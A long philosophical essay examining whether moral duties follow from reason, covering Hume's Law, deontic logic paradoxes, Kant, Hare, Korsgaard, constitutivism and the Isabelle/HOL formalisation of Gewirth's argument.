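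Russell's exception to Hume's Law is narrow, though one might complain that it exempts whatever breaks the law. It covers only conclusions on which every possible moral standard would agree, so it doesn't help anyone deduce from the facts which standard is right. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, a response to an earlier version of Russell's work, says that the law is simply false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Oddie, in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy*, likewise argues that some purely natural propositions entail purely normative ones.

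These theorems threaten moral rationalism less than people often suppose. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's book of the same name, Pigden (2025) notes that similar barriers exist elsewhere. We can't deduce a claim about all swans from claims about particular swans, or a claim about the future from claims about the past, but nobody concludes that general claims and predictions are neither true nor false. Similarly, moral claims may be true even if they don't follow from non-moral ones. A rationalist like Clarke can accept Hume's Law and say that reason grasps some moral premises directly, though he can't deduce them from non-moral facts.

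### What about the meaning of a promise?

Logic in this strict sense does not depend on what most words mean. "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone, but it does once we add that bachelors are unmarried men. Someone might try to derive duties from facts in the same way, by adding a definition.

In 1964, the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive a duty from facts. In his example, Smith promises to pay Jones five dollars. Searle argued that promising means placing oneself under an obligation, so anyone who understands the word "promise" can infer that Smith ought to pay.

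James and Judith Thomson objected that promises do not always bind. Smith may have promised the same money to someone else, or may need it to save a relative from starving. So Searle has to add "other things being equal", which seems to mean that Smith has no stronger duty to do something else, and that is a moral claim. Pigden thinks Searle's argument partly survives this objection, because Searle can still conclude that Smith ought to pay if nothing overrides the promise, and this conditional is itself a moral claim.

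R. M. Hare raised a stronger objection. A chess player in check ought to get out of it, but that "ought" holds only within the rules of chess. Smith's duty to pay likewise holds only within the rules of promising. A deducer could learn those rules as an anthropologist might, and work out exactly what they require, without concluding that it ought to follow them.

Hume himself linked facts to morality by defining virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approval, and then looking at which traits have that effect. Pigden thinks the definition is false, and anyone who rejects it will want an argument that doesn't rely on what the word "virtue" means.

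### Can commands have a logic?

The "ought" sentences so far might be true or false. But people also express duties as commands, such as "Wade in!", which are neither true nor false. In the 1930s, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen noticed a puzzle here. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so commands apparently can't be premises or conclusions. Yet if someone tells you to keep all your promises, and you have promised to feed the cat, it seems to follow that you are to feed the cat.

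One way out of Jørgensen's dilemma is to replace each command with a statement that can be true or false, such as "the rules of this household require you to feed the cat". Ordinary logic applies to such statements. But this gives the agent only a belief about the household's rules, not a duty to follow them.

Another option is to redefine "valid" for commands. We might say that one command follows from another if nobody could obey the second without obeying the first. You can't feed both cats without feeding the black one, so "feed the black cat" follows from "feed both cats". This gives commands a logic without making them true or false, but it doesn't provide a reason to obey any of them.

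A rationalist who thinks moral judgements are true or false can avoid the dilemma by reasoning with "ought" sentences instead of commands. A sentimentalist who thinks moral judgements are feelings still has to explain why people seem to argue validly about right and wrong. The deducer needs the "ought" sentences because it has only beliefs, and it cannot believe a command such as "Wade in!".

### A calculus of duties

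Deontic logic is the formal logic of "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright started its modern study in 1951. Its best-known version, standard deontic logic, uses the same possible worlds as Russell's proof. An act is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. There must be at least one ideal world.

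Suppose that the only way to save the drowning stranger is to wade in, and that the deducer accepts that it ought to save the stranger. The possible worlds are then of three kinds:

| World | Deducer wades in | Stranger is saved | Ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | No |

The stranger is saved in every ideal world, so only worlds like World 1 can be ideal. In those worlds the deducer wades in, so it ought to wade in. It has derived this new duty from an existing duty and a fact about the river.

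Now suppose the deducer has also promised a doctor to stay out of cold water, and accepts that it ought to keep the promise. It can do so only in worlds like World 3, where the stranger drowns. No world satisfies both duties, so none can be ideal, but the logic requires at least one ideal world. The deducer can therefore see that its duties conflict, but it has no way to tell from the conflict which one to give up.

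Some philosophers think people can have two duties that they can't both fulfil. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who felt bound both to stay with his mother and to leave and join the Free French. Standard deontic logic implies that at least one of those duties was not real, which is a substantial moral view to build into a logic.

### Ross's letter and Chisholm's neighbours

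The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross showed that logic can derive odd duties from ordinary ones. If you ought to post a letter, then according to standard deontic logic you ought to post it or burn it, because every world in which you post it is a world in which you post it or burn it. But it seems absurd to derive a duty that you could fulfil by burning the letter. Prior's example about tea and New Zealanders also adds an alternative with "or", but Ross's adds it inside the "ought".

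Defenders of the logic reply that the conclusion is true but misleading. The agent still has the original duty to post the letter, so burning it is still wrong. That is a fair answer as long as the agent remembers all its duties. An agent that considered only one derived duty and carried it out by the easiest means might burn the letter and treat the duty as fulfilled.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised a more serious problem in 1963. He asked readers to consider four sentences:

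1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

This story is consistent. Jones has let his neighbours down, and he would make things worse by telling them to expect him. But in standard deontic logic, the first two sentences entail that he ought to tell them, since he goes in every ideal world and tells them in every ideal world where he goes. The last two entail that he ought not to tell them, so an everyday lapse produces a contradiction in the logic.

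We could try to avoid this by rewriting the third sentence to match the form of the second, as "It ought to be that, if Jones does not go, he does not tell them." This removes the contradiction, but the new sentence is only trivially true. Jones goes in every ideal world, so anything is true of all the ideal worlds in which he stays at home. "It ought to be that, if Jones does not go, he burns down the neighbours' house" would be just as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that in many systems of this kind the sentences either contradict one another or fail some other plausible test, such as being independent of one another.

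Ideal worlds contain no wrongdoing, so they provide no guidance on what to do after it. One remedy is to rank all the worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into ideal and not ideal. If Jones stays at home, he then ought to do whatever he does in the best worlds where he stays at home. Other remedies take time into account, so that the duty to tell the neighbours lapses once it is too late to go.

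These repairs make deontic logic much more useful to an agent in an imperfect world, but they require more moral information from whoever sets it up. Logic does not supply the ranking of worlds that determines how bad a broken promise is compared with a missed visit.

### Starting with no duties

An agent that starts with no duties can still prove a few sentences containing "ought". In standard deontic logic, it ought to be that the stranger either drowns or doesn't, because one or the other happens in every possible world. Nobody could violate an obligation like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists such logically necessary obligations among the problems for the system.

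Russell's method shows why the agent can't get any further. Suppose the facts leave it open whether the agent wades in. We can then count only worlds where it stays on the bank as ideal. All the facts remain true, but "the agent ought to wade in" is false, so it doesn't follow from the facts. The same argument works for any act the agent could avoid, so the agent can prove from facts alone that it ought to do something only if it can't avoid doing it.

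An agent with one moral premise can derive many duties, but it will reason just as carefully from a premise against interfering with strangers as from one in favour of saving them. To choose between such premises by reason, a rationalist needs something other than deduction from facts, such as direct insight into a moral truth or a premise that no agent can consistently deny. Alan Gewirth tried to find a premise of the second kind in an agent's own purposes.

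### The tortoise

In 1895, Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it does not accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other.

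Achilles says that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this as a third premise, but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles adds that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts that as a fourth premise, and they are still adding premises months later.

Achilles's mistake is to treat a rule of inference as another premise. However many premises the tortoise accepts, it must still draw the conclusion from them, and adding more premises cannot replace that step. So even the deducer has a disposition to draw conclusions, in addition to its premises. Nobody could have argued it into that disposition, because it would already have needed the disposition to follow the argument.

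This weakens one objection to sentimentalism, that a moral agent's concern for others is arbitrary unless she can justify it from premises. The deducer can't justify its habit of inference from premises either without using that habit. It doesn't follow that logic depends on sentiment, since a pocket calculator gets from 2 + 3 to 5 without caring about the answer.

The tortoise problem also has a practical version, in which an agent accepts "I ought to go in" but stays where it is. If we tell it that it ought to do what it ought to do, it agrees and still doesn't move. Hume put a similar challenge to the rationalists when he wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". In 1995, the British philosopher Simon Blackburn used the tortoise comparison to argue that deliberation moves an agent only with the help of something that facts and reason do not control.

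Korsgaard could answer that being moved by one's reasons is part of being rational, just as drawing the obvious conclusion is. If so, the agent on the bank has the same kind of fault as Carroll's tortoise. The comparison is good but not exact, because the tortoise fails to believe something that follows from its other beliefs, while the agent may believe everything it should. To show that the agent is irrational as well as unhelpful, a rationalist has to find an inconsistency in its will rather than in its beliefs.

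## Is acting immorally a failure of consistency?

Kant believed that every immoral act involves an inconsistency of this kind. Hare and Korsgaard later defended versions of this idea. Hare looked for the inconsistency in how people use the word "ought", and Korsgaard in what a person has to value to choose anything. If any of them is right, a rational agent could work out its duties by checking its own choices against one another, without relying on sympathy.

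### Kant's universal law test

Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a moral law has to hold for every rational being. If lying is wrong, it is wrong for non-human rational beings too, so the rule against lying can't depend on feelings that humans happen to have.

Most practical advice depends on an aim. "Keep your promises, or nobody will lend to you" doesn't apply to someone who never needs a loan. Kant calls this kind of advice a hypothetical imperative. A moral command, which he calls a categorical imperative, applies whatever the agent wants. He reasons that such a command can't rely on any particular aim, so it can require only that the agent act on a principle that could serve as a law for everyone.

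A maxim is the principle behind an action, and Kant holds that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. To test a maxim, you state what you propose to do, when and why. You then imagine that everyone in that situation does the same, as if by a law of nature, and ask whether you can consistently will that world while acting on your maxim in it.

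One of Kant's examples is a man whose maxim is to borrow money when he needs it by promising to repay it, though he knows he never can. If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing promises to repay. But the man's plan works only if the lender believes him, so he relies on a practice that his maxim would destroy if it were a universal law. Kant concludes that we can't conceive of this maxim as a universal law without contradiction.

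Kant objects to lying because the liar can't want everyone to do the same. He isn't just warning that lies have bad results, since he admits that a false promise can sometimes benefit the person who makes it.

Another of Kant's characters is well off and sees other people struggling, but he doesn't want to help them, though he wishes them no harm. We can conceive of his maxim as a universal law, because a world where nobody helped anybody could exist. Kant even thinks it might go better than one where people chatter about sympathy and cheat each other whenever they can. But he thinks the man cannot will that law, because the man may one day need help himself, and the law would leave him with no hope of getting it.

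Philosophers call the liar's problem a contradiction in conception and the unhelpful man's problem a contradiction in will. For Kant, the liar violates a strict duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience. The unhelpful man violates a wide duty, which is usually taken to leave us some choice about whom to help and how much. The bystander's maxim might be to leave strangers to drown when rescuing them would get his clothes wet. Everyone could follow that rule, but the bystander can't will that they do if he would want someone to pull him out of the river.

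One well-known problem with the test is that its result depends on how we word the maxim. If the borrower's maxim is to make false promises only on the third of March to lenders called Ferdinand, everyone could act on it and promising would survive. Kant can reply that this isn't the borrower's real maxim, since the borrower doesn't care about the date or the name. That is a good reply, but it means we need to know people's real reasons to apply the test, and Kant himself says we can never be certain of our own.

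The test also seems to rule out some innocent plans. Someone who swims at six in the morning because the pool is empty could not carry out that plan if everyone came at six for the same reason. We could reply that the swimmer deceives nobody, but then deception, rather than inconsistency, explains why the false promise is wrong.

The argument for helping has a different weakness. It assumes the agent will want help. Kant describes a man who is cold by temperament, bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do the same. Such a man might sincerely accept a world in which no one helps anyone. Kantians usually answer that anyone with goals must want help to be available in case those goals require it. This is plausible for human beings, who can never be sure of managing alone. It doesn't apply to the deducer, which has no goals, and it would have little force against a planner powerful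 enough never to need help.

Kant also qualifies the claim that wrongdoers contradict themselves. He says a wrongdoer doesn't want everyone to follow his maxim, but wants others to keep obeying the rule while he makes an exception for himself. If he judged by reason alone, his will would contain a contradiction, since he treats the rule as binding on everyone and yet not on him. But because he judges partly by his desires, Kant says there is "actually no contradiction here", only desire resisting reason.

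This explains how people can knowingly do wrong without being confused. But it also suggests that the inconsistency arises only for people who accept the rule. A liar who regards honesty as merely a habit of other people that he can exploit doesn't contradict himself. Kant thinks every rational agent accepts the moral law, but at this stage of the *Groundwork* he admits that he has not yet proved that such a law exists.

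### A feeling that reason produces

Kant does not think a moral agent needs sympathy. He imagines a kind man whose grief has extinguished all his concern for others, but who still helps them out of duty. Kant says the man's help has genuine moral worth only once he acts from duty alone. He says the same of a man who has always been indifferent to other people's suffering but helps them out of duty.

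But these men still have some feeling. Kant says that a person who acts from duty acts from respect for the moral law, and he concedes in a footnote that this respect is "a feeling self-effected through a concept of reason". Other feelings come from the way things affect us, and he thinks they amount to inclination or fear. We feel respect when we recognise that a law binds us, even against our self-love. Kant insists that the feeling is an effect of the law on us and not its cause.

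Kant and Hume therefore agree that moral people have a characteristic feeling, but disagree about where it comes from. Hume would ask how a thought could produce this feeling in someone who didn't already care about anything relevant. Kant doesn't explain this in detail in the footnote.

Kant held that a will with no desires opposed to reason would do what is right without experiencing the moral law as a command. Respect is how the law affects creatures who can be tempted to break it, so a perfectly rational agent might not need respect. The deducer has no temptations, but Kant's point doesn't apply to it because it has no will.

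### Hare's debtor

Hare hoped to get a similar result from the meaning of "ought". He thought a moral "ought" has two logical features. It is universal, because anyone who uses it is committed to making the same judgement about every relevantly similar case. In an example from the online profile *Richard Hare*, someone reasons badly when he says it is wrong for you to break a promise to him, but not for him to break the same promise to you in exactly the same situation. "Ought" is also prescriptive, because sincerely accepting "I ought to do this" involves accepting the instruction "Let me do this".

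Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, goes through an example that Hare published in 1963. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to have their debtors put in prison. B is wondering whether he ought to do this to A, and Hare's argument runs as follows:

1. B says, "I ought to put A in prison for not paying me."
2. Since "ought" is universal, B must accept that anyone in his position ought to put his debtor in prison.
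3. C is in that position, so B must accept that C ought to put him in prison.
4. Since "ought" is prescriptive, B must accept "Let C put me in prison".
5. B hates the thought of prison and can't sincerely accept this.
6. So B must withdraw his original judgement.

The argument works equally well if C is imaginary, so it does not depend on B being afraid of C. B must ask what he now prescribes for a case in which he is the debtor, and he needs enough imagination to take that case seriously.

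B can't consistently say that he ought to imprison A, but Hare's argument does not show that B ought to let A go. Hare accepted that his method could only reject moral judgements, not establish them.

B can reach step 4 using only the facts and the logic of "ought", but the remaining steps depend on his dislike of prison. An agent with no preferences could accept "Let C put me in prison" just as easily as "Let C leave me alone", so it would have no reason to withdraw the original judgement or any other universal principle. In the riverbank example, someone who says that people ought never to interfere with strangers must be willing to prescribe that others leave him to drown. Most people can't do that, but an agent that doesn't care whether it drowns can. The deducer wouldn't even reach step 4, because it can't believe a command.

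In 1981, Hare tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the method. He argued that B can't fully know what prison would be like for A without acquiring a preference, as strong as A's, not to be imprisoned if he were in A's position. Suppose that A's aversion to prison has a strength of 10 and B's wish to put him there has a strength of 3. Once B fully imagines being A, he has a preference of 10 against the imprisonment, which outweighs his original 3, so he can no longer prescribe it. Applying this to everyone affected gives a form of utilitarianism, on which people should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength.

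This would give the agent positive duties, but it relies on a doubtful claim about knowledge. A cruel jailer may know very well how much A dreads prison without sharing any of that dread. Hume would say that when B does come to share it, the cause is sympathy.

B can also avoid the argument in several ways. He can refuse to apply his principle to C, in which case Hare says he isn't making a moral judgement. He can look for a relevant difference between his own debt and A's, but he must also count that difference when it works against him. Or he can have A locked up without claiming that he ought to. Hare concedes that logic can't force anyone to make moral judgements, so a planner that uses "ought" only when it is convenient isn't necessarily inconsistent.

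Hare was more troubled by the fanatic, who believes so firmly in punishing debtors that he sincerely accepts that C should imprison him too. Hare thought most would-be fanatics would change their minds if they vividly imagined being the victim. But he admitted that someone could imagine this and still not change his mind, and that person would have followed the argument perfectly and endorsed imprisoning everyone who doesn't pay.

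Other critics questioned whether morality has to be universal in Hare's sense. Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a pacifist who says he ought not to fight but can't condemn people who responsibly decide otherwise. The pacifist still seems to be making a moral judgement. MacIntyre suspected that Hare had mistaken the liberal ideal of judging everyone by the same standard for part of the meaning of "morality". Don Locke thought the requirement was trivial, since it amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is unlikely to accept that Hare's theory is logically valid.

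### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

An agent can avoid Hare's argument by not making moral judgements. Korsgaard wants an argument that applies to anyone who makes choices at all.

She thinks sentiment alone can't provide this, because feelings may lose their authority when we reflect on them. She imagines a lawyer whose late client left his fortune to medical research. The lawyer finds a more recent will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. The lawyer could secretly destroy it, though she would hate herself for it. But she has read Hume and believes people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts are usually harmful. Destroying this will would do only good, so her disapproval now seems baseless to her. It may still stop her, but she no longer sees it as a reason to hold back. If she is thorough, she will also ask why she should care about doing good.

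Korsgaard's own argument starts from this ability to question one's motives:

1. A reflective agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act.
2. To treat the desire as a reason, the agent has to endorse it, which requires some principle for deciding which desires to act on.
3. The agent's principles express a "practical identity", which is a description under which it values itself, such as being a parent or a doctor.
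4. An agent can give up many of these identities, but it can't do without any, because it would then have no reasons to act.
5. Human beings need a practical identity because they are reflective creatures. So anyone who treats their identity as a source of reasons must also value their own humanity, meaning their nature as a creature of this kind.
6. Other people have the same humanity, so one must value theirs too.

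Korsgaard acknowledges that the early steps don't lead to morality, because an agent might adopt the principle of satisfying whatever desire it has at the moment, or of serving its own lifelong interests. Morality comes in only with the last two steps, which are the most controversial.

Step 5 may not follow, because something can confer a status without having it, as a queen can make someone a knight without being a knight. If my projects matter only because I value them, my ability to value things could give them their importance without being important itself. Korsgaard would answer that I can't keep taking my choices seriously while thinking that I don't matter. That may be a fact about human psychology, but it's harder to show that it is a rule of reason.

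Korsgaard herself says that consistency isn't enough to establish Step 6. If my humanity gives me reasons, consistency requires me to accept that your humanity gives you reasons. But a chess player can accept that her opponent has a good reason to try to win and still not want him to succeed.

Korsgaard's solution is that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially public. She borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. If I call your name and you keep walking, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. Or suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. Korsgaard says you would resent it, not just dislike it, and would think that the other person had an obligation to stop. If you think so just because you are a person, you must admit that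 you have the same obligation to the stranger.

This is a good description of how ordinary people argue, but it isn't clear that every rational agent must respond this way. If the drowning stranger shouts "Help!", the deducer can infer that the stranger wants to be rescued without treating the request as a reason to act. The example of torment also relies on resentment, which is a sentiment. If an agent would hate being tormented but wouldn't think that anyone was obliged to stop, it could disregard the torment of others without contradicting itself.

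A planner might never get past step 1. Korsgaard says that in nonhuman animals desire is the same as will, since they don't ask whether their desires are reasons. Even a very intelligent planner is like this if it pursues a fixed goal without questioning it.

### The coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard illustrated the problem with an imagined, ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs relevant to his aim, chooses effective means to it and has thought carefully about whether it is what he really wants.

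If Korsgaard is right, this Caligula must be making a mistake somewhere. Perhaps he values himself as a tormentor, and even values the humanity that lets him have such an identity. He knows that his victims have reasons to escape, and he designs the prison with those reasons in mind. He admits that he would hate to be in their place, but this only confirms that his methods work. He denies that their reasons give him any reason to stop.

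It is also hard to show that the tormentor is inconsistent using Kant's test or Hare's. He may not be able to will that everyone torment everyone else, since he would be among the victims, but he never claimed that his maxim was fit to be a law. If Hare asks whether he ought to torment people, he can decline to use the word "ought". Kant remarked that self-control and calm reflection, though valuable in a good person, make a villain more dangerous and more abominable.

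Sharon Street, an American philosopher, accepts that such a Caligula would have reason to torment people, because she agrees with Williams that an agent's reasons depend on what it already values. Korsgaard holds that some moral judgements are true from every agent's point of view, including Caligula's.

Describing a coherent Caligula does not prove that he is possible. People can imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, but there is a proof that no such number exists. To show that a coherent Caligula is also impossible, Korsgaard needs to identify his mistake. Pointing out that cruel people often end up lonely and distrusted doesn't help, because that shows only that cruelty is unwise for someone who wants company and trust.

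### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard's approach is a kind of constitutivism, the view that moral or rational requirements follow from what it is to be an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, compares such requirements with the rules of chess. Someone who systematically ignores the rules isn't playing chess, and constitutivists think that someone who systematically ignores the requirements of agency isn't an agent.

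Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, thinks that the requirements of agency can't give anyone a reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess can't give anyone a reason to play chess. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists consider essential to agency. For Korsgaard, this aim is to make oneself into a unified agent by living up to one's principles. When told that its movements therefore don't count as actions, the shmagent replies that it is perfectly happy to perform "shmactions" instead. If we need a further reason to be agents, then not all reasons come from agency.

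Ferrero replies that we can't step outside agency the way we can step outside a game like chess. Someone who plays a game, quits it or considers whether to play it is acting as an agent. We also use our agency when we ask whether we have reason to be agents, because asking for and responding to reasons is what agents do. So a shmagent that demands a reason to be an agent is already exercising the agency it claims not to care about.

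People can still lose their agency. They fall asleep, and someone could deliberately take a drug that would permanently destroy their ability to reason. But they would still be weighing reasons when deciding whether to take it. Ferrero also grants that some beings may be wholly indifferent to reasons. He thinks these beings don't refute constitutivism, because they aren't taking part in the argument.

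His reply works against a shmagent that argues, but being unable to leave a game doesn't give someone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may still ask why he should try to win. A constitutivist can answer that this question makes sense only because the prisoner has reasons that don't come from chess, whereas an agent has no source of reasons outside agency. Enoch denies this last claim, so the answer alone won't persuade him.

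Constitutivists could also say that they don't need to show that anyone has reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they have no further reason to be agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood where agency's central norm gets its authority.

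Even if these replies succeed, they don't show that agency requires morality. Ferrero defines agency as the ability to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to take part in giving and asking for them. He doesn't try to derive specific duties from this definition. Caligula meets it, since he isn't a shmagent and can discuss his reasons with anyone who asks.

Constitutivists could define agency more richly, so that only someone who values humanity counts as an agent. Caligula would then not be an agent, but he could reply, as Enoch's shmagent does, that he doesn't mind. He could also still plan and argue, so agency in this richer sense would not be inescapable. Constitutivists therefore need a definition of agency that is thin enough to be inescapable but still has moral consequences.

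It is also unclear how much morality they could get from it. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) examines a version that aims to establish requirements not to interfere with other people's exercise of rational agency. These requirements would condemn Caligula, but an agent could satisfy them while letting the stranger drown. Alan Gewirth thought a thin starting point was enough, and that anyone who acts for any purpose must accept that other people have rights.

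## Does Gewirth's proof bind every agent to respect rights?

Gewirth, an American moral philosopher, set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Like Kant, he wanted a moral principle that no rational agent could reject. He started from something that even Caligula has to admit, which is that he does things on purpose. The argument runs in the first person, so that any agent can try it on itself:

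1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I count this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means claiming that other people ought not to take them from me.
6. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent.
7. So I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

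Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of the people they affect as well as their own.

In step 2, "good" means something the agent values enough to go to some trouble over, whether or not it is morally good. Caligula counts his victims' suffering as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's actions by one's own unforced choice. Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, gives life, food and health as examples of the most basic things agents need, and accurate information and new knowledge as examples of less basic ones.

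Gewirth argues that each agent, because it acts, has to accept that its own freedom is valuable. He doesn't start by assuming that anyone's freedom is valuable. The agent makes the first value judgement itself by pursuing something, and Gewirth works out what else it is then committed to. He hopes to get around Hume's Law this way.

Under step 6, agents can't make exceptions for themselves. Suppose Caligula says he has the right because he is emperor. He would then have to accept that he would lose the right if he lost the throne. But a deposed Caligula would still have purposes and need freedom and well-being, so by step 5 he would still have to claim the right. He therefore can't make it depend on being emperor, or on anything else an agent might lack.

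If the argument works, the drowning stranger has a right to be helped as well as a right not to be pushed in. Gewirth and the legal philosopher Beyleveld hold that agents need help, as well as non-interference, when they can't protect themselves. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld adds that the duty to help lapses if helping would do disproportionate damage to the helper's own freedom or well-being. Wet clothes aren't disproportionate damage, so a planner on the riverbank would have to go in, even if it cared nothing for the stranger. The duty doesn't bind the deducer, because it has no purposes and step 1 is false of it.

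### What the computer checked

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into a formal language and checked it with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They used a version of deontic logic that can handle cases like Chisholm's neighbours. In their first version, they proved that each agent can correctly say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019, they added a stronger version, in which each agent must also accept that every other agent has this right.

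The program verified that the conclusion follows from the axioms. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

They also used a tool called Nitpick to check that the axioms don't contradict one another, since contradictory axioms entail everything. Nitpick searches for a model, meaning a miniature universe in which all the axioms are true, and it found one with a single individual and two possible worlds. The model needs two worlds because, under the axioms, an individual could have freedom and well-being but could also lack them. One model is enough to prove consistency. But a universe with one inhabitant has no conflicts of interest, so it doesn't make the axioms any more plausible for agents who compete.

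Isabelle can't check whether the axioms are true. Given the axioms that all agents are hedgehogs and that Caligula is an agent, it would certify the proof that Caligula is a hedgehog. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not trying to defend Gewirth's theory or compare it with its rivals.

To make the proof go through, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated as such:

- If an agent necessarily holds something good, and it is possible, then it ought to be pursued.
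- If something is obligatory, then it is also obligatory that it be possible.
- Whoever is an agent is essentially an agent, so anyone who counts as an agent from their own point of view counts as one from everyone else's.
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not possible.

Step 5 follows from these premises in a few inferences. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, and so nobody ought to interfere with them. The program defines a right as an obligation on everyone not to interfere, so I have a right to both.

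"Necessarily" in the first premise means that the agent is committed to the value just by being an agent. Without that word, every passing wish would create an obligation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this premise the weakest they could find that would suffice.

They call the second premise "ought implies *ought to* can", and it is stronger than the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can". Given his aim, a burglar who wants the silver ought to climb in through the kitchen window, but it doesn't follow that the householder ought to leave the window unlocked. Gewirth says something like the second premise, but he specifies that both "oughts" must have the same sense and rest on the same criterion. By the criterion of the burglar's convenience, the householder ought to leave the window unlocked, but she has no reason to care about that criterion.

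The last premise is false if taken literally, since an earthquake or an illness can make well-being impossible without anyone interfering. The formal proof depends on this premise to replace "this is possible" with "nobody interferes with this". The flaw may be fixable, and it matters less than whose criterion the "ought" relies on.

### Need and right

Bernard Williams thought the argument failed at step 5. As Beyleveld reports, Williams accepted that if being a rational agent were enough to give me a right, it would be enough to give you one too. But he denied that I have to claim a right in the first place.

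Williams first objects that one person's reasons aren't automatically reasons for anyone else. A chess player can accept that her opponent has good reason to try to win without thereby having a reason to help her win. Similarly, each of us can reasonably demand that others leave us free without being bound by their demands for the same.

Williams also thought that step 5 would prove too much. I want my particular projects to succeed as much as I want anything. If wanting others not to interfere with my freedom required me to claim a right to it, I would also have to claim a right that nobody interfere with any of my projects, which is absurd.

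His third objection is that I don't have to make any rule about interference. If I had to make a rule either allowing or forbidding people to take my freedom, I would forbid it. But I could make neither rule and just defend myself.

R. M. Hare made a similar objection to Gewirth in 1984. He argued that an agent can want to be left alone, and act to ensure it, without judging that others ought to leave it alone. This fits his view that logic can't force anyone to make moral judgements.

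The formal version avoids these objections only because of how it treats "ought". In the program, "good" always means good for a particular agent, but "ought" can vary with the circumstances and not with whose interests are at stake. So the first added premise takes us from "this is necessarily good for Caligula" to "this ought to be so", which is no longer relative to Caligula.

If we put the labels back, the proof would show that, for Caligula's purposes, nobody ought to interfere with Caligula, and that, for the stranger's purposes, nobody ought to interfere with the stranger. Caligula could accept both statements and keep tormenting people, since only the first concerns his own purposes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation in the first premise as instrumental, but the program cannot mark it as such, so it becomes an obligation on everybody else.

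The formal proof therefore assumes what Williams and Hare deny. The last step, from "I" to everyone, is just logic, as Gewirth claimed, but it is easy because the proof's "ought" is already impersonal. Formalizing the argument was still useful, because anyone who rejects the conclusion can now point to the axioms they reject.

### Beyleveld's defence

Beyleveld agrees that Williams refutes the argument he describes, but says it isn't Gewirth's. On Beyleveld's account, the agent, Albert, bases his claim to a right on the principle that one ought either to take the necessary means to one's end or to give up the end, rather than on wanting or needing his freedom. Beyleveld thinks that anyone who rejects this principle doesn't understand what it is to act for a purpose.

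Freedom and well-being are means to every end, so Albert must accept that he ought to defend them unless he is willing to damage his own ability to act. He must accept this because he is an agent, whatever his purposes. Brenda, another agent, must accept the corresponding claim about herself for the same reason. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must regard Brenda's will, not his own, as the final authority over what happens to her.

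I don't think this closes the gap. All parents ought to feed their own children for the same reason, that they are parents, but it doesn't follow that one parent has to leave the last loaf for another. Similarly, Albert and Brenda may have the same reason to defend themselves, but it is a reason for Albert to defend Albert and for Brenda to defend Brenda.

Beyleveld considers a reply of this sort, in which Albert might say that he is doing no more than an earthquake that makes it impossible for Brenda to defend herself. Beyleveld answers that Albert acts on purpose, and that by overriding Brenda's will he treats his own will as the authority over her. But people can override someone's will without claiming any authority to do so, as when a pickpocket takes a wallet without thinking he has authority over it.

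Beyleveld has a better answer to the objection that step 5 proves too much. Albert could drop any of his projects and still be an agent, but he needs freedom and well-being whatever he decides to do. So even if step 5 is valid, it doesn't give him a right to succeed in everything he attempts.

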